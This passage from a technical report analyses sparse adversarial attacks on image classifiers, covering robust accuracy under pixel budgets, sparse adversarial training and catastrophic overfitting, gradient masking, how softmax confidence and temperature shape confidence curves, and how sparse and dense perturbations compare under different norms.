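| ResNet-50, standard | 17.6% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained by Salman and colleagues | 19.1% | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained by Wong and colleagues | 16.9% | 7.6% | 4.6% |
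| ResNet-18, L∞-trained by Salman and colleagues | 11.4% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| XCiT-S12, L∞-trained by Debenedetti and colleagues | 46.1% | 28.4% | 14.7% |

At 20 pixels the three ResNet-50s have almost the same accuracy. At 100 pixels the two L∞-trained ones still classify more than ten times as many images correctly as the standard one, though fewer than 5% of the total. Results at a single budget can therefore be misleading about the effect of training. The XCiT is much more accurate at every budget, but it differs from the ResNets in both design and training, so the table doesn't separate the effects of the two.

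### Training against sparse attacks

In sparse adversarial training, Sparse-PGD first attacks each batch of training images for 20 steps. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to help it label the attacked images correctly. Zhong and Liu let the attack change far more pixels during training than in the later test. For example, they trained the sAT network in the table with a budget of 120 pixels.

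A variant, sTRADES, builds on an established method called TRADES, which trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the network's output changes under attack. sTRADES reached 89.8% accuracy on clean images and 61.7% under the ensemble at 20 pixels, compared with 84.5% and 36.2% for sAT.

On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of sAT is thus about nine points below the standard network's 93.9%, and that of sTRADES is about four points below. But on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Zhong and Liu's sAT network labelled 86.2% of clean images correctly, slightly more than their standard network's 83.0%. On traffic-sign photographs the two were practically equal, at 99.8% and 99.9%.

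The extra computing time is harder to avoid. Ordinary training evaluates the network and computes a gradient once per batch. Twenty attack steps repeat this twenty more times, so each batch takes roughly 21 times as much work. Switching to Sparse-RS, which does not need gradients, doesn't solve the problem because the attack is weak when limited to a few steps. Zhong and Liu found that training with 20 steps of Sparse-RS gave hardly any robustness.

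Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained with a single attack step instead. Robust accuracy at 20 pixels fell from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES and from 36.2% to zero for sAT. In this kind of failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to withstand the weak attack it trains on but remains vulnerable to others. One of their networks correctly classified 77.5% of clean images and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, but the attack ensemble fooled it on every image.

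In training against dense attacks, catastrophic overfitting arises because the one-step attack changes the colour values by the wrong amounts. To test whether that was also the cause here, Zhong and colleagues scaled the one-step perturbations down. Accuracy never fell below 69.1%, so changing those pixels by the right amount would not have helped the attack much. The ensemble's successful perturbations also differed from the one-step ones at many pixels. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the one-step attack chooses the wrong pixels. A larger training budget partly makes up for this by including more pixels, but the network trained with a budget of 120 pixels had a clean accuracy of only 32.5%.

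Training against sparse attacks is also unstable. Training adjusts the network's weights by following the slope of the loss, and this works best when the slope changes gradually. But a tiny change in the weights can make the attack switch to entirely different pixels, which changes the slope abruptly.

Zhong and colleagues derive an upper bound on the size of the jump, which grows with the distance between the old and new perturbations. Two perturbations of 120 pixels each can be up to √720 ≈ 26.8 apart in L2, if they share no pixels and every colour value in those pixels changes by the full range. The greatest possible distance is about 3.5 with a dense L∞ limit of 8/255, and 1 with an L2 limit of 0.5.

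Their remedy smooths the loss in two ways. They replace hard labels, which put all the weight on one class, with soft labels that spread some of it over other classes. They also use a trade-off loss, as TRADES does, in which one part is computed on the clean image and so doesn't depend on which pixels the attack changes. They report that smoothing the loss this way prevents catastrophic overfitting and greatly narrows the gap between one-step and 20-step training.

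### How a weak attack draws a false curve

The sAT network is also the clearest example of how much a budget curve can depend on the attack. The table shows its robust accuracy under two attacks in the ensemble, as reported in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. The Sparse-PGD results are for the stronger of its two versions at each budget.

| Pixel budget k | Under Sparse-PGD | Under Sparse-RS |
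|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.1% | 73.0% |
| 10 | 78.1% | 59.2% |
| 15 | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% |
| 30 | 72.0% | 19.5% |

Sparse-RS shows that changing 30 pixels can lower this network's accuracy by at least 65 points. Sparse-PGD alone gives a drop of only about 12 points. Its accuracy curve is also almost flat, which wrongly suggests that the network is insensitive to the number of pixels changed.

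The cause is gradient masking, which means that the gradient no longer leads an attack to damaging changes even though such changes exist. The sAT network was trained against Sparse-PGD itself, and its training loss falls whenever that attack fails, whether the damaging pixels have gone or the gradient merely points away from them. In this network the gradient does point away, since the pixels it ranked highest tended to be slightly less useful to the attacker than the others. Sparse-RS doesn't use the gradient, so masking doesn't affect it. Masking is usually suspected when a black-box attack does much better than a white-box one.

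Zhong and Liu attribute the masking to the pixel limit, since returning to the permitted set after a step can move the attack far from the direction the gradient gave. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* attributes it to accepting every step without checking it. Gradient-guided Random Search supports the second explanation, since it uses the same misleading gradients and still lowers the sAT network's accuracy to 34.8% at 20 pixels. On the sTRADES network it lowers accuracy to 58.0%, compared with 61.4% for Sparse-RS, but only to 87.2% when it accepts every swap. The paper leaves open why it beats Sparse-RS on the sTRADES network, where none of the single-swap measurements favours following the gradient.

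Earlier work on sparse training had the same problem. Zhong and Liu also tested a network trained against PGD₀. At 20 pixels, its robust accuracy was 56.0% under PGD₀ but 2.4% under the ensemble, so almost all of its apparent robustness was specific to the attack used in training.

Random search can also give a misleading curve, making accuracy appear to fall more slowly than it does. On the ImageNet XCiT, Sparse-RS reduced accuracy to 51.2%, 40.3% and 34.0% at 20, 50 and 100 pixels, while the stronger version of Sparse-PGD reduced it to 48.0%, 30.5% and 15.8%. The gradient is informative for this model, and a random search that doesn't use it makes slow progress among 50,176 pixels. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS was still improving when it reached its limit of 10,000 evaluations.

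### How far the best curves may still be off

Even the ensemble's curves are upper bounds on robust accuracy. Counting an image as broken if either the ensemble or Gradient-guided Random Search breaks it lowers robust accuracy further. For the standard CIFAR-10 network at five pixels, it drops from 5.7% to 5.0%. At 20 pixels, it drops from 6.3% to 3.8% for the L∞-trained network and from 35.2% to 31.9% for sAT.

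For networks trained against sparse attacks, the remaining error is probably much larger. Zhong and Liu also ran the ensemble with changes confined to small square patches, whose positions the attack could choose. Two patches of 3 by 3 pixels contain at most 18 pixels, so any attack that succeeds with them is also possible with a budget of 20 freely chosen pixels.

| Network | Attack | Robust accuracy |
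|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 20 free pixels | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | two 3 × 3 patches | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 free pixels | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | two 3 × 3 patches | 46.7% |
| ImageNet subset, sAT | 200 free pixels | 61.2% |
| ImageNet subset, sAT | two 10 × 10 patches | 10.0% |

On the standard network, the free-pixel attack is stronger than the patch attack, as expected. On sTRADES and the ImageNet network, the patch attack is stronger, even though the free-pixel attack is allowed to change the same pixels. If both tests used the same networks, as their identical clean accuracies suggest, the free-pixel search missed some successful attacks, and true robust accuracy is at most 46.7% for sTRADES at 20 pixels and at most 10.0% for the ImageNet network at 200 pixels.

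Zhong and Liu take the patch results as a sign that training against scattered pixels doesn't fully protect against other kinds of perturbation. But a pair of patches is also a permitted sparse perturbation, and the ensemble failed to find it. Training against Sparse-PGD may have made scattered attacks hard to find without removing the weakness. The sAT network's curve on CIFAR-10 may therefore look straight partly because the search missed successful attacks, and the true curve could fall considerably faster. The same error would change the standard network's curve much less, because that curve is already close to zero at eight pixels.

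## At what point does confidence in the correct label collapse?

Budget curves do not show how the network's confidence changes before the predicted label does. That change depends on how the softmax turns logits into probabilities.

Suppose that only two labels matter, the correct one with logit a and a wrong one with logit b. The logit margin is m = a − b, and the softmax gives

confidence = exp(a) ÷ (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m)).

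Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(a) gives the second form. Confidence is 50% when the margin is zero, and equal changes in the margin can change confidence by very different amounts.

If an image has a margin of 10 and each changed pixel removes 2, then after three pixels the margin is 4 and confidence is still 98%. After five pixels the margin is 0 and confidence is 50%, and after seven the margin is −4 and confidence is 2%. The first pixel lowers confidence by 0.03 percentage points and the fifth by 38, although both remove the same amount of margin. Confidence alone would make the first three pixels look harmless and the network's failure look sudden.

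A fall in confidence from 90% to 10% always requires the margin to fall by 4.4 units (twice the natural logarithm of 9). In the example, confidence stays above 90% for the first 3.9 pixels, then falls to 10% over the next 2.2. A larger starting margin lengthens this plateau but does not change how steep the drop is. An image that starts at a margin of 3, or 95% confidence, has almost no plateau.

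The formula can be inverted to give the margin from a confidence p, as m = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). This casts doubt on some comparisons of published percentages. Rounding hides which of the two failed one-pixel attacks by Vargas and Su mentioned earlier did more harm, even though the fall from 99% to 52% looks far more damaging than the one from 100% to 99%. If two labels held nearly all the probability, the first attack reduced the margin by about 4.5. The second reduced it by 4.6 if the rounded "100%" stood for 99.99%, but by only 0.9 if it stood for 99.6%.

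### Temperature and calibration

How steeply confidence drops also depends on the temperature T, a number that a developer can divide all the logits by before the softmax. With two labels, confidence is then 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m ÷ T)). The table shows the same example at three temperatures.

| Pixels changed | Margin | Confidence, T = 0.5 | Confidence, T = 1 | Confidence, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
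| 0 | 10 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| 1 | 8 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 6 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 81.8% |
| 3 | 4 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 73.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 62.2% |
| 5 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 6 | −2 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 37.8% |
| 7 | −4 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 26.9% |

Confidence falls abruptly at T = 0.5 and almost evenly at T = 4. Dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change their order, so the tie comes at the fifth pixel in all three columns.

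Developers choose T to calibrate a network, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at other levels. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), the most widely used correction for a trained network is to fit a single T that makes the correct labels of held-out images most probable. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues with showing that modern high-accuracy networks are systematically overconfident. Correcting overconfidence requires a T above 1, which flattens the curve. But *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an average fitted temperature of 0.62 for two networks that classify brain scans, because both were slightly underconfident. That value multiplies every margin by 1.6 and makes any collapse steeper.

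Two teams could attack the same network by changing the same pixels in the same way and publish very different confidence curves because only one of them had calibrated it. Calibration on clean images also does not make confidence trustworthy under attack, since the fitted temperature T reflects how often the network errs on those clean images.

### When more than two labels compete

With many labels, confidence depends on the correct label's lead over each of the others:

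confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over all wrong labels).

With more than two labels, the margin is the correct label's lead over the next-highest label, so the two-label formula gives only an upper limit on confidence. Suppose an ImageNet network scores the correct label 5 units above each of the other 999. The prediction is still correct, but its confidence is 13%, compared with 99.3% if there were only one other label.

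When the correct label ties with its strongest rival, its confidence can range from an equal share among all labels (10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet) to 50%. Temperature also affects confidence at the tie. If two of ten labels tie and the other eight have logits 4 lower, the tied labels each have 47% confidence at T = 1 but only 20% at T = 4.

In the one-pixel attack on AlexNet, the wrong labels the classifier chose had about 23% confidence on average, and Su and colleagues mention one with 5.53%. If the highest probability is 5.53%, at least 19 of the 1,000 labels must share the total, but the other 981 could have practically none. The figure therefore doesn't establish that the distribution was nearly uniform, which is how Su and colleagues interpret it.

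*Calibration Attacks* (2024) studies attacks designed to change a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted label. A confidence curve could therefore drop steeply for an image that never counts as broken in a budget curve.

### Does the margin really fall steadily?

The worked example assumes that every pixel has the same effect on the margin and that these effects add up. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports measurements relevant to both assumptions. The researchers ran a search on CIFAR-10 test images 1,000 to 1,999 and the first 500 ImageNet validation images, stopped it just before step 1,000, and examined 64 images per network that the network still labelled correctly. By then the search had long since replaced most of its random starting pixels with useful ones.

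The near-additivity mentioned earlier comes from a test on these images. The correlation between the effect of a swap and the summed effects of its removal and addition was 0.95 on the standard CIFAR-10 network and at least 0.98 on the 16 others. Pairs of pixels therefore interfere with each other very little at this stage. However, the test covers only single swaps late in a search, not the whole path from the clean image to the boundary. A high correlation is also easier to reach if removals vary much more in their effects than additions do, because the removal then accounts for most of the variation in both the swap's effect and the sum.

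Croce and Hein built an attack around a similar idea. It first tries extreme colours at each pixel separately and ranks these one-pixel changes by how far they push the logits towards a wrong label. One change usually isn't enough, so the attack then draws k changes at random from the top of the ranking and applies them together. This can work well only if changes that are harmful individually are generally still harmful when combined.

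The 2026 paper reports the size of a pixel's effect as the average margin the image regains when one changed pixel, picked at random, gets its original colour back. The last column of the table is calculated from those values, assuming two competing labels, T = 1 and equal effects for all pixels.

| Networks | Margin per changed pixel | Pixels needed for a fall from 90% to 10% confidence |
|---|---|---|
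| CIFAR-10, standard | 2.38 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, nine trained against dense attacks | 0.16 to 0.36 | 12 to 27 |
| CIFAR-10, two trained against sparse attacks | 0.22 and 0.32 | 20 and 14 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 0.13 | 33 |
| ImageNet, four trained against dense attacks | 0.03 to 0.06 | 72 to 133 |

The standard CIFAR-10 network is close to the worked example, so its confidence should typically collapse within about two pixels. By the same arithmetic, confidence on the other networks should decline gradually. "Sudden collapse" may therefore be a fair description only of small standard networks.

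Margins can't be compared directly across networks, though. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes it lose ten times as much margin per pixel but doesn't change its labels. The number of pixels needed to change a label depends on the starting margin divided by the margin lost per pixel, and scaling the logits doesn't change this ratio. The table lists only the margin lost per pixel.

The 64 images are also difficult to attack, since the search had failed on them for almost 1,000 steps. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, changing 20 pixels at 0.13 each would reduce the margin by only 2.7, yet the attacks in the previous section cut this network's robust accuracy to 17.6% at 20 pixels. Many images must therefore start with small margins or lose more margin per pixel than these 64 do. If they lose more per pixel, their confidence would fall faster than the table suggests.

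The assumption that changed pixels have equal effects is false. On the four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, undoing a change chosen using the gradient restored 35% to 37% less margin than undoing an average one. The averages also cover only pixels that the search had already selected. On one L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, each changed pixel accounted for an average of 0.27 of the drop in margin. Changing another pixel from the 0.1% ranked highest by the gradient lowered the margin by only 0.07 on average, and changing one of the rest raised it slightly.

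The order in which pixels are changed matters when their effects are unequal. Suppose changing five pixels reduces a margin of 10 by 4, 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, bringing it to zero.

| Pixels changed | Confidence, largest effect first | Confidence, smallest effect first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 81.8% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 62.2% | 98.2% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The same five pixels produce a gradual decline in one order and an abrupt collapse in the other. An attacker who always finds the best k pixels would produce the gradual decline. If effects add up exactly, the best set consists of the k most damaging pixels, so each added pixel reduces the margin by no more than the one before. Any plateau in confidence then comes from the softmax. A late, sudden drop in the margin itself would be a sign that pixels reinforce each other.

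### Curves that researchers have measured

Very few studies plot confidence directly against the number of changed pixels, partly because attacks with a fixed pixel limit need a separate run for each limit and most stop at the first wrong label. The closest equivalents are tests that blank out an image's pixels in order of importance, but they don't choose colours that mislead the classifier. Other published curves don't have the number of changed pixels on the horizontal axis.

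Su and colleagues plotted confidence in the correct label over the 100 rounds of their one-pixel search, using 30 successfully attacked images per network from the Kaggle copy of CIFAR-10 and 15 from ImageNet. Confidence dropped abruptly between two rounds for some images and declined smoothly for others. The decreases were smaller on AlexNet. The researchers take the steady fall in the average as a sign that the search works as intended, but the average could hardly rise, because a new candidate replaces an old one only if it scores better.

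Every point on these curves represents an image with one changed pixel, so the curves show how quickly the search finds a good pixel and colour. An abrupt drop may mean that the search jumped to a much better pixel, or that a modest improvement crossed the steep part of the softmax. Telling the two apart would require the logits.

*One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* has similar curves for a detector with two labels, where confidence is exactly the logistic function of the margin. For one image of a dividing cell, the best of the first random candidates brought confidence down to almost 50%. A few rounds later it was below 10%, and after 40 rounds it reached its minimum of about 3%. The margin therefore fell from roughly 0 to −2.2 within a few rounds, then took most of the 40 rounds to reach −3.5.

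In that study, changing one pixel lowered median confidence from 96% to 14% across 3,749 images of dividing cells, which implies that the median margin fell by 5, from 3.2 to −1.8. This is more than the average pixel lowered it on the standard CIFAR-10 network, but here the search had picked the best pixel it could find. The sample also leaves out 1,594 images, about 30% of those attacked, on which the search stopped after its first round with hardly any change in confidence.

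The results for the reverse attack, meant to make normal cells look like dividing ones, contradict each other. The paper reports that the score rose above 50% on 173 of 205 images (84%), which would put the median above 50%, but it gives a median of 31% after the attack.

The clearest plot of logits is for a dense attack. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed all the pixels in a picture of a handwritten 4, both along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method and in the opposite direction, and plotted the ten logits against the size of the change. The plots were nearly piecewise linear. The correct label had the highest logit only in a narrow range around the original image, and wrong labels had the highest logit over wide ranges. The logits became extreme when the changes were large.

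When the logits of the two leading labels change linearly with amplitude, so does their difference, and confidence follows the same S-shaped curve as in the worked example, with amplitude in place of pixel count. The plot supports this account for one image and one network. The account doesn't carry over directly to sparse attacks, because they make large colour changes, for which linear predictions often fail. The effects of different pixels can still add up as long as each pixel's effect doesn't depend on the other pixels, even if that effect varies irregularly with the size of the colour change.

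*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) comes somewhat closer to testing single pixels. It plots how the predicted label's probability changes with the size of a step up or down in one colour value of a random pixel, using whichever direction lowers the probability more. On average, the probability falls fairly steeply as the step grows, although for some colour values it eventually rises again. The paper's attack accumulates such steps, one colour value at a time, so its record of probabilities would be close to a curve of confidence against the number of colour values changed, for randomly chosen positions.

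### Where the attacker stops

Most published confidence figures come from the end of an attack, so they depend on when the attacker chose to stop. Some attackers aim for the decision boundary. *DeepFool* (2015), for example, defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest one that changes the label, which leaves the correct label and its rival almost tied. The sparse attack of Carlini and Wagner starts with every pixel free to change and, in each round, locks the least influential pixels at their original values, until locking more would make the attack fail. The remaining set of pixels is small, though possibly not the smallest that would work.

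The last pixel a sparse attack changes usually overshoots the tie between the correct and wrong labels. If only two labels are competing, a pixel that shifts their logit gap by 2.4 on the standard CIFAR-10 network could leave confidence in the wrong label anywhere between 50% and 92%. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, a pixel that shifts the gap by 0.13 could raise it to 53% at most. Two attacks with the same stopping rule can therefore end with very different confidence in the wrong label merely because a single pixel has more effect in one network.

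Other attackers stop at a preset confidence. Su and colleagues used a 50% threshold on the Kaggle images, and average confidence in the wrong label was 79.39% with one pixel changed, 79.17% with three and 77.09% with five. Changing more pixels made the attack succeed more often but did not raise this average, as expected if the search stops soon after the label changes. The average also depends on which images the attack succeeds on. On the all-convolutional network, choosing the pixel and colour at random succeeded on fewer images than the evolutionary search but with a higher average confidence of 87.73%, probably because random guesses succeed on the easier images.

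The success rate also depends on the threshold. On the cancer detector, 91% of the 3,749 attacks brought confidence in the correct label below 50%, while 24% brought it below 5%. With two labels, confidence falls below 50% when the margin drops below 0, and below 5% when the margin drops below about −2.9.

The largest reported drops in confidence come from attacks that continue past the decision boundary. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) describes an attack that changes only the background of an image to maximize the network's loss. It altered about 49.1% of the pixels, and average confidence in the correct label fell from 71% to 0.02%. The predicted label may have changed long before confidence fell that far, so the result doesn't show how many of those pixels the attack needed.

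*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measured how well confidence in the predicted label separates clean images from densely attacked ones. In random pairs of one clean and one attacked image, the clean image had the higher confidence 37% of the time with an L∞ limit of 2/255, 10.5% with 4/255, and only 2.3% with 8/255. The attack keeps raising confidence in the wrong label after it has overtaken the correct one, so the most heavily attacked images are classified with the most confidence.

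Confidence in the wrong label also depends on the kind of network. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked handwritten digits with an amplitude of 0.25, a standard network's average confidence in its errors was 97.6%. A network with adversarial training made far fewer errors, but its average confidence in them was still 81.4%. A shallow radial basis function network, which gives high scores only near patterns it has learned, mislabelled 55.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 1.2% in those errors.

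## How do a few large changes compare with small changes to every pixel?

A dense attack under the common L∞ limit of 8/255 can change every colour value by up to about 3% of its range, while a sparse attack can change a handful of values by their whole range. The best-known explanation of why dense attacks work also gives a way to compare the two.

Goodfellow and colleagues start with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the colour values. If each of n colour values moves by e in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by e × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The fall grows with n even if e stays the same, so many changes that are each too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score. Digital images usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels. A classifier should ignore changes smaller than the gap between levels, but a linear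 one adds them up like any others.

A deep network is not linear, but for small changes its slopes act like the weights. To first order, a dense attack of amplitude e lowers the margin by

e × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|),

where g₁ to gₙ are the slopes of the margin. A sparse attack collects only the slopes belonging to its k pixels. In return, it multiplies each slope by the distance from that colour value to the end of its range, which can be as much as 1.

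Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a margin of 1.5 and all its 3,072 slopes have size 0.02. An attack that moves every value by 8/255 lowers the margin by 1.93, which changes the label. Moving one pixel's three color values over their full range lowers the margin by 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, so a sparse attack needs 25 pixels to reach the boundary and about 32 to match the dense attack. When all slopes are equal, the share of pixels a sparse attack must change to match a dense one equals the fraction of the full range by which the dense attack moves each value, here 3.1%.

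A sparse attack needs fewer changes when the slopes are unequal, because the attacker can choose the colour values with the steepest slopes. If the slopes follow a bell curve around zero, changing about 26 colour values over their full range has the same effect as the dense attack, compared with 96 if the slopes are equal. So even a perfectly linear network could be vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

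Goodfellow and colleagues support their account with the fast gradient sign method, which finds the best possible L∞ attack on a linear classifier with two labels. With an amplitude of 0.25, it raised such a classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits, the error rate under attack was 99.9% for a shallow classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network. They argue that deep networks must behave almost linearly if an attack that needs so little computation succeeds. This evidence is limited, because a single step can succeed whenever most slopes have the right sign, even if the margin falls by much less than the slopes predict.

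### When chance picks the pixels

A sharper test lets the attacker change only k randomly chosen pixels out of the image's d. On average, these pixels account for k/d of the sum of absolute slopes, so under an L∞ limit the predicted fall in the margin is k/d of what it would be if every pixel could change.

Under an L2 limit of r, the best attack on a linear classifier changes each colour value in proportion to its slope g, which lowers the margin by r × √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²). If the attacker can change only a random k of the d pixels, those pixels hold a share k/d of the sum of squares on average, so the margin falls by about √(k/d) as much as in the full attack. With 1% of the pixels, the attacker keeps 10% of the effect under an L2 limit, compared with 1% under an L∞ limit. The L2 attacker does better because an L2 limit allows larger changes to the chosen pixels when the others stay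 fixed, which an L∞ limit forbids.

The same argument applies to all Lp sizes, which are calculated by raising each change to the power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. The shrinking factor is (k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

| Limit | Best change to a linear classifier | Fall in the margin | Factor with k of d pixels at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ of e | Every colour value by e | e × sum of absolute slopes | k/d |
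| L2 of r | Each colour value in proportion to its slope | r × root of the summed squares | √(k/d) |
| L1 of B, with B at most 1 | Everything on the steepest colour value | B × largest absolute slope | Near 1 unless k/d is small |

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, derived this rule and tested it on a small network for handwritten digits, a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For each image, they chose a new random set of colour values and changed only those, using 16 steps of projected gradient descent. They chose individual colour values rather than whole pixels, which doesn't affect the share. They tested every combination of 32 limits on perturbation size and 32 set sizes on the two smaller datasets, and of eight limits and eight set sizes on 10,000 ImageNet images.

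The reported success rate is the network's error rate under attack, so it includes images that the network mislabels even without an attack. The attack also needed an adapted step size, because with some standard settings it never reached the limit, which would have made attacks on a small set of pixels look less effective than they were.

Each set size has its own curve of attack success against the permitted size of the change, and smaller sets need larger changes to reach the same success. When Godfrey and colleagues multiplied the L∞ limit by k/d, the ImageNet curves almost coincided. Multiplying by √(k/d) did the same under L2, and the other two networks showed the same pattern. They judged the match by looking at the plots. With this scaling, someone who has measured attacks on the whole image can estimate how well an attacker would do with a random tenth of it.

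They also observe that success drops markedly only when the share of colour values changed falls below about 10%. By their own rule, this threshold must vary with the amplitude limit, so it isn't a fixed property of the network. If a dense attack already succeeds at one tenth of the permitted amplitude, the attacker can leave 90% of the colour values unchanged and still succeed. With a tighter limit, leaving that many unchanged would greatly reduce the attack's success.

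The colour range also limits the scaling rule. To match a dense attack of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ten random pixels would need an amplitude of about 3.2, but the maximum is 1. At that maximum, the attacker needs at least 32 random pixels. Successful attacks with fewer pixels depend on finding unusually damaging ones, or on effects that the slopes do not predict.

Under an L1 limit, 1/q is zero, so the formula implies that the share doesn't matter. This can't be right for very small sets, because they usually miss the steepest colour values. Godfrey and colleagues found that the curves came together for large shares but not for small ones. They tried a correction based on the largest slope expected in a random set, which helped with the smallest sets but overcorrected the middle-sized ones. Some curves turned down at the largest limits, and the researchers suspect that their L1 attack was not working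 properly.

The derivation also approximates the average of a square root by the square root of the average, which is slightly too high. If the slopes follow a bell curve, the true average is about 20% lower for a single colour value, but the difference is negligible for hundreds of values.

An analysis by Shafahi and colleagues implies instead that the number of free colour values has no effect under L2 and L∞ limits. That doesn't fit the measured curves, but Godfrey and colleagues, who also examine the analysis, do not call it refuted, because it rests on a chain of inequalities that might come out differently with other approximations.

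### Random directions and a curved boundary

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had earlier proved a related result for L2 in *Robustness of classifiers*. In what they call semi-random noise, m directions in image space are chosen at random, and the attacker looks for the shortest adversarial perturbation that combines only those directions. With one direction this is random noise, and with all n directions it is an ordinary L2 attack.

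For a linear classifier, the shortest semi-random perturbation, which uses only m random directions out of n, is about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest perturbation overall. If the attacker can use 1% of the directions, it is ten times as long, which may still be hard to see in a photograph. With ten labels and 250 random directions, the theorem's formulas give a ratio between 0.85 and 1.22 times √(n/m) for at least 97.8% of random draws.

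The theorem extends to nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary is flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary from one side without crossing it, at the point where the boundary curves most sharply. This radius must be at least about five times the image's distance from the boundary if the attacker can use all directions, and at least 500 times that distance if the attacker can use only 1% of them, because the attacker then has to travel farther and the boundary can curve away more along the way. If the condition holds, curvature lowers the theorem's lower bound by at most 12.5% and raises its upper bound by at most 45%. Fawzi and colleagues report that the √(n/m) rule closely matched measurements on deep networks.

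A semi-random perturbation is dense even when m is small, because a random direction generally involves every pixel in the image. Godfrey and colleagues tried both random directions and random colour values on handwritten digits under an L2 limit, and the results were similar. The results may differ on other networks. If a handful of pixels held nearly all the slope, most random sets of pixels would miss them, while random directions would always include each of them to some degree.

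### Which of the two is larger?

Twenty pixels of a CIFAR-10 image contain 60 colour values. Changing each by the full range gives a perturbation with an L1 size of 60 and an L2 size of √60 ≈ 7.7. The dense change of 8/255 in the table at the start of this report has an L1 size of 96 and an L2 size of 1.7. The dense perturbation is therefore 1.6 times as large by L1, but the sparse one is more than four times as large by L2 and 32 times as large by L∞.

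A sparse perturbation that changes each of its pixels by the full range has a larger L2 norm than a dense one that changes every pixel by a fraction e of that range if it covers more than e² of the pixels. It also has a larger L1 norm if it covers more than e of them. For e = 8/255, these thresholds are 0.1% and 3.1% of the pixels, or about one pixel and 32 pixels on CIFAR-10. Nearly all the sparse attacks in this report's CIFAR-10 results fall between the two thresholds, so they are larger than the dense perturbation in L2 but smaller in L1.

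The comparison helps to explain why training against dense attacks protects so little against sparse ones. A common L2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is the distance produced by changing one colour value by half its range. Turning a single pixel from black to white produces a distance more than three times as large. Training under this limit therefore never includes the large changes to individual pixels that sparse attacks use, so a network can have excellent results within the limit and still fail outside it.

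### The same total, spread thin

An L1 limit makes the comparison cleaner, because concentrated and spread-out attacks can use the same total. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* kept the L1 limit and added a cap on how far any single colour value could move. The L1 limit was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and 20 on ImageNet. Without the cap, an attacker can use up a limit of 4 by changing four colour values across their full range, but with a cap of 8/255 the attacker has to change at least 128.

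The experiment covered three attacks on six combinations of dataset and standard network, or 18 settings. In each, the researchers lowered the cap in steps from 64/255 to 2/255 and selected the lowest one that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success. The selected cap was at most 32/255 in every setting and at most 8/255 in 11 of them. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success, but the caps are more informative than this median, which is high partly because the selection rule required at least 95%.

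The perturbations did spread out. The median of the largest single change fell by about 80%. The study also measures an effective number of changed values, which is the square of the L1 size divided by the square of the L2 size. For the two-pixel example from the start of this report, it is 1.1² ÷ 0.49 ≈ 2.5, slightly less than the true count of 3 because the changes are unequal. In the 18 settings, the effective number nearly tripled (median).

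On CIFAR-10, one attack fooled a ResNet-18 on 96.0% of the correctly labelled images with no cap on the size of the changes, and on 92.7% with a cap of 16/255. On ImageNet, a cap of 4/255 shrank the largest change by 97%, but the same attack's success rate against a ResNet-50 fell only from 89.0% to 85.0%.

A linear network would behave in much the same way. An uncapped attacker changes only the few colour values with the steepest slopes, while a capped one also has to change values with smaller slopes. If the slopes follow a bell curve, however, the next steepest are not much smaller. Spreading an L1 size of 4 over 128 colour values instead of four still achieves about 70% of the fall in the margin. Many attacks still succeed with this smaller fall, because they would have gone well past the boundary without a cap.

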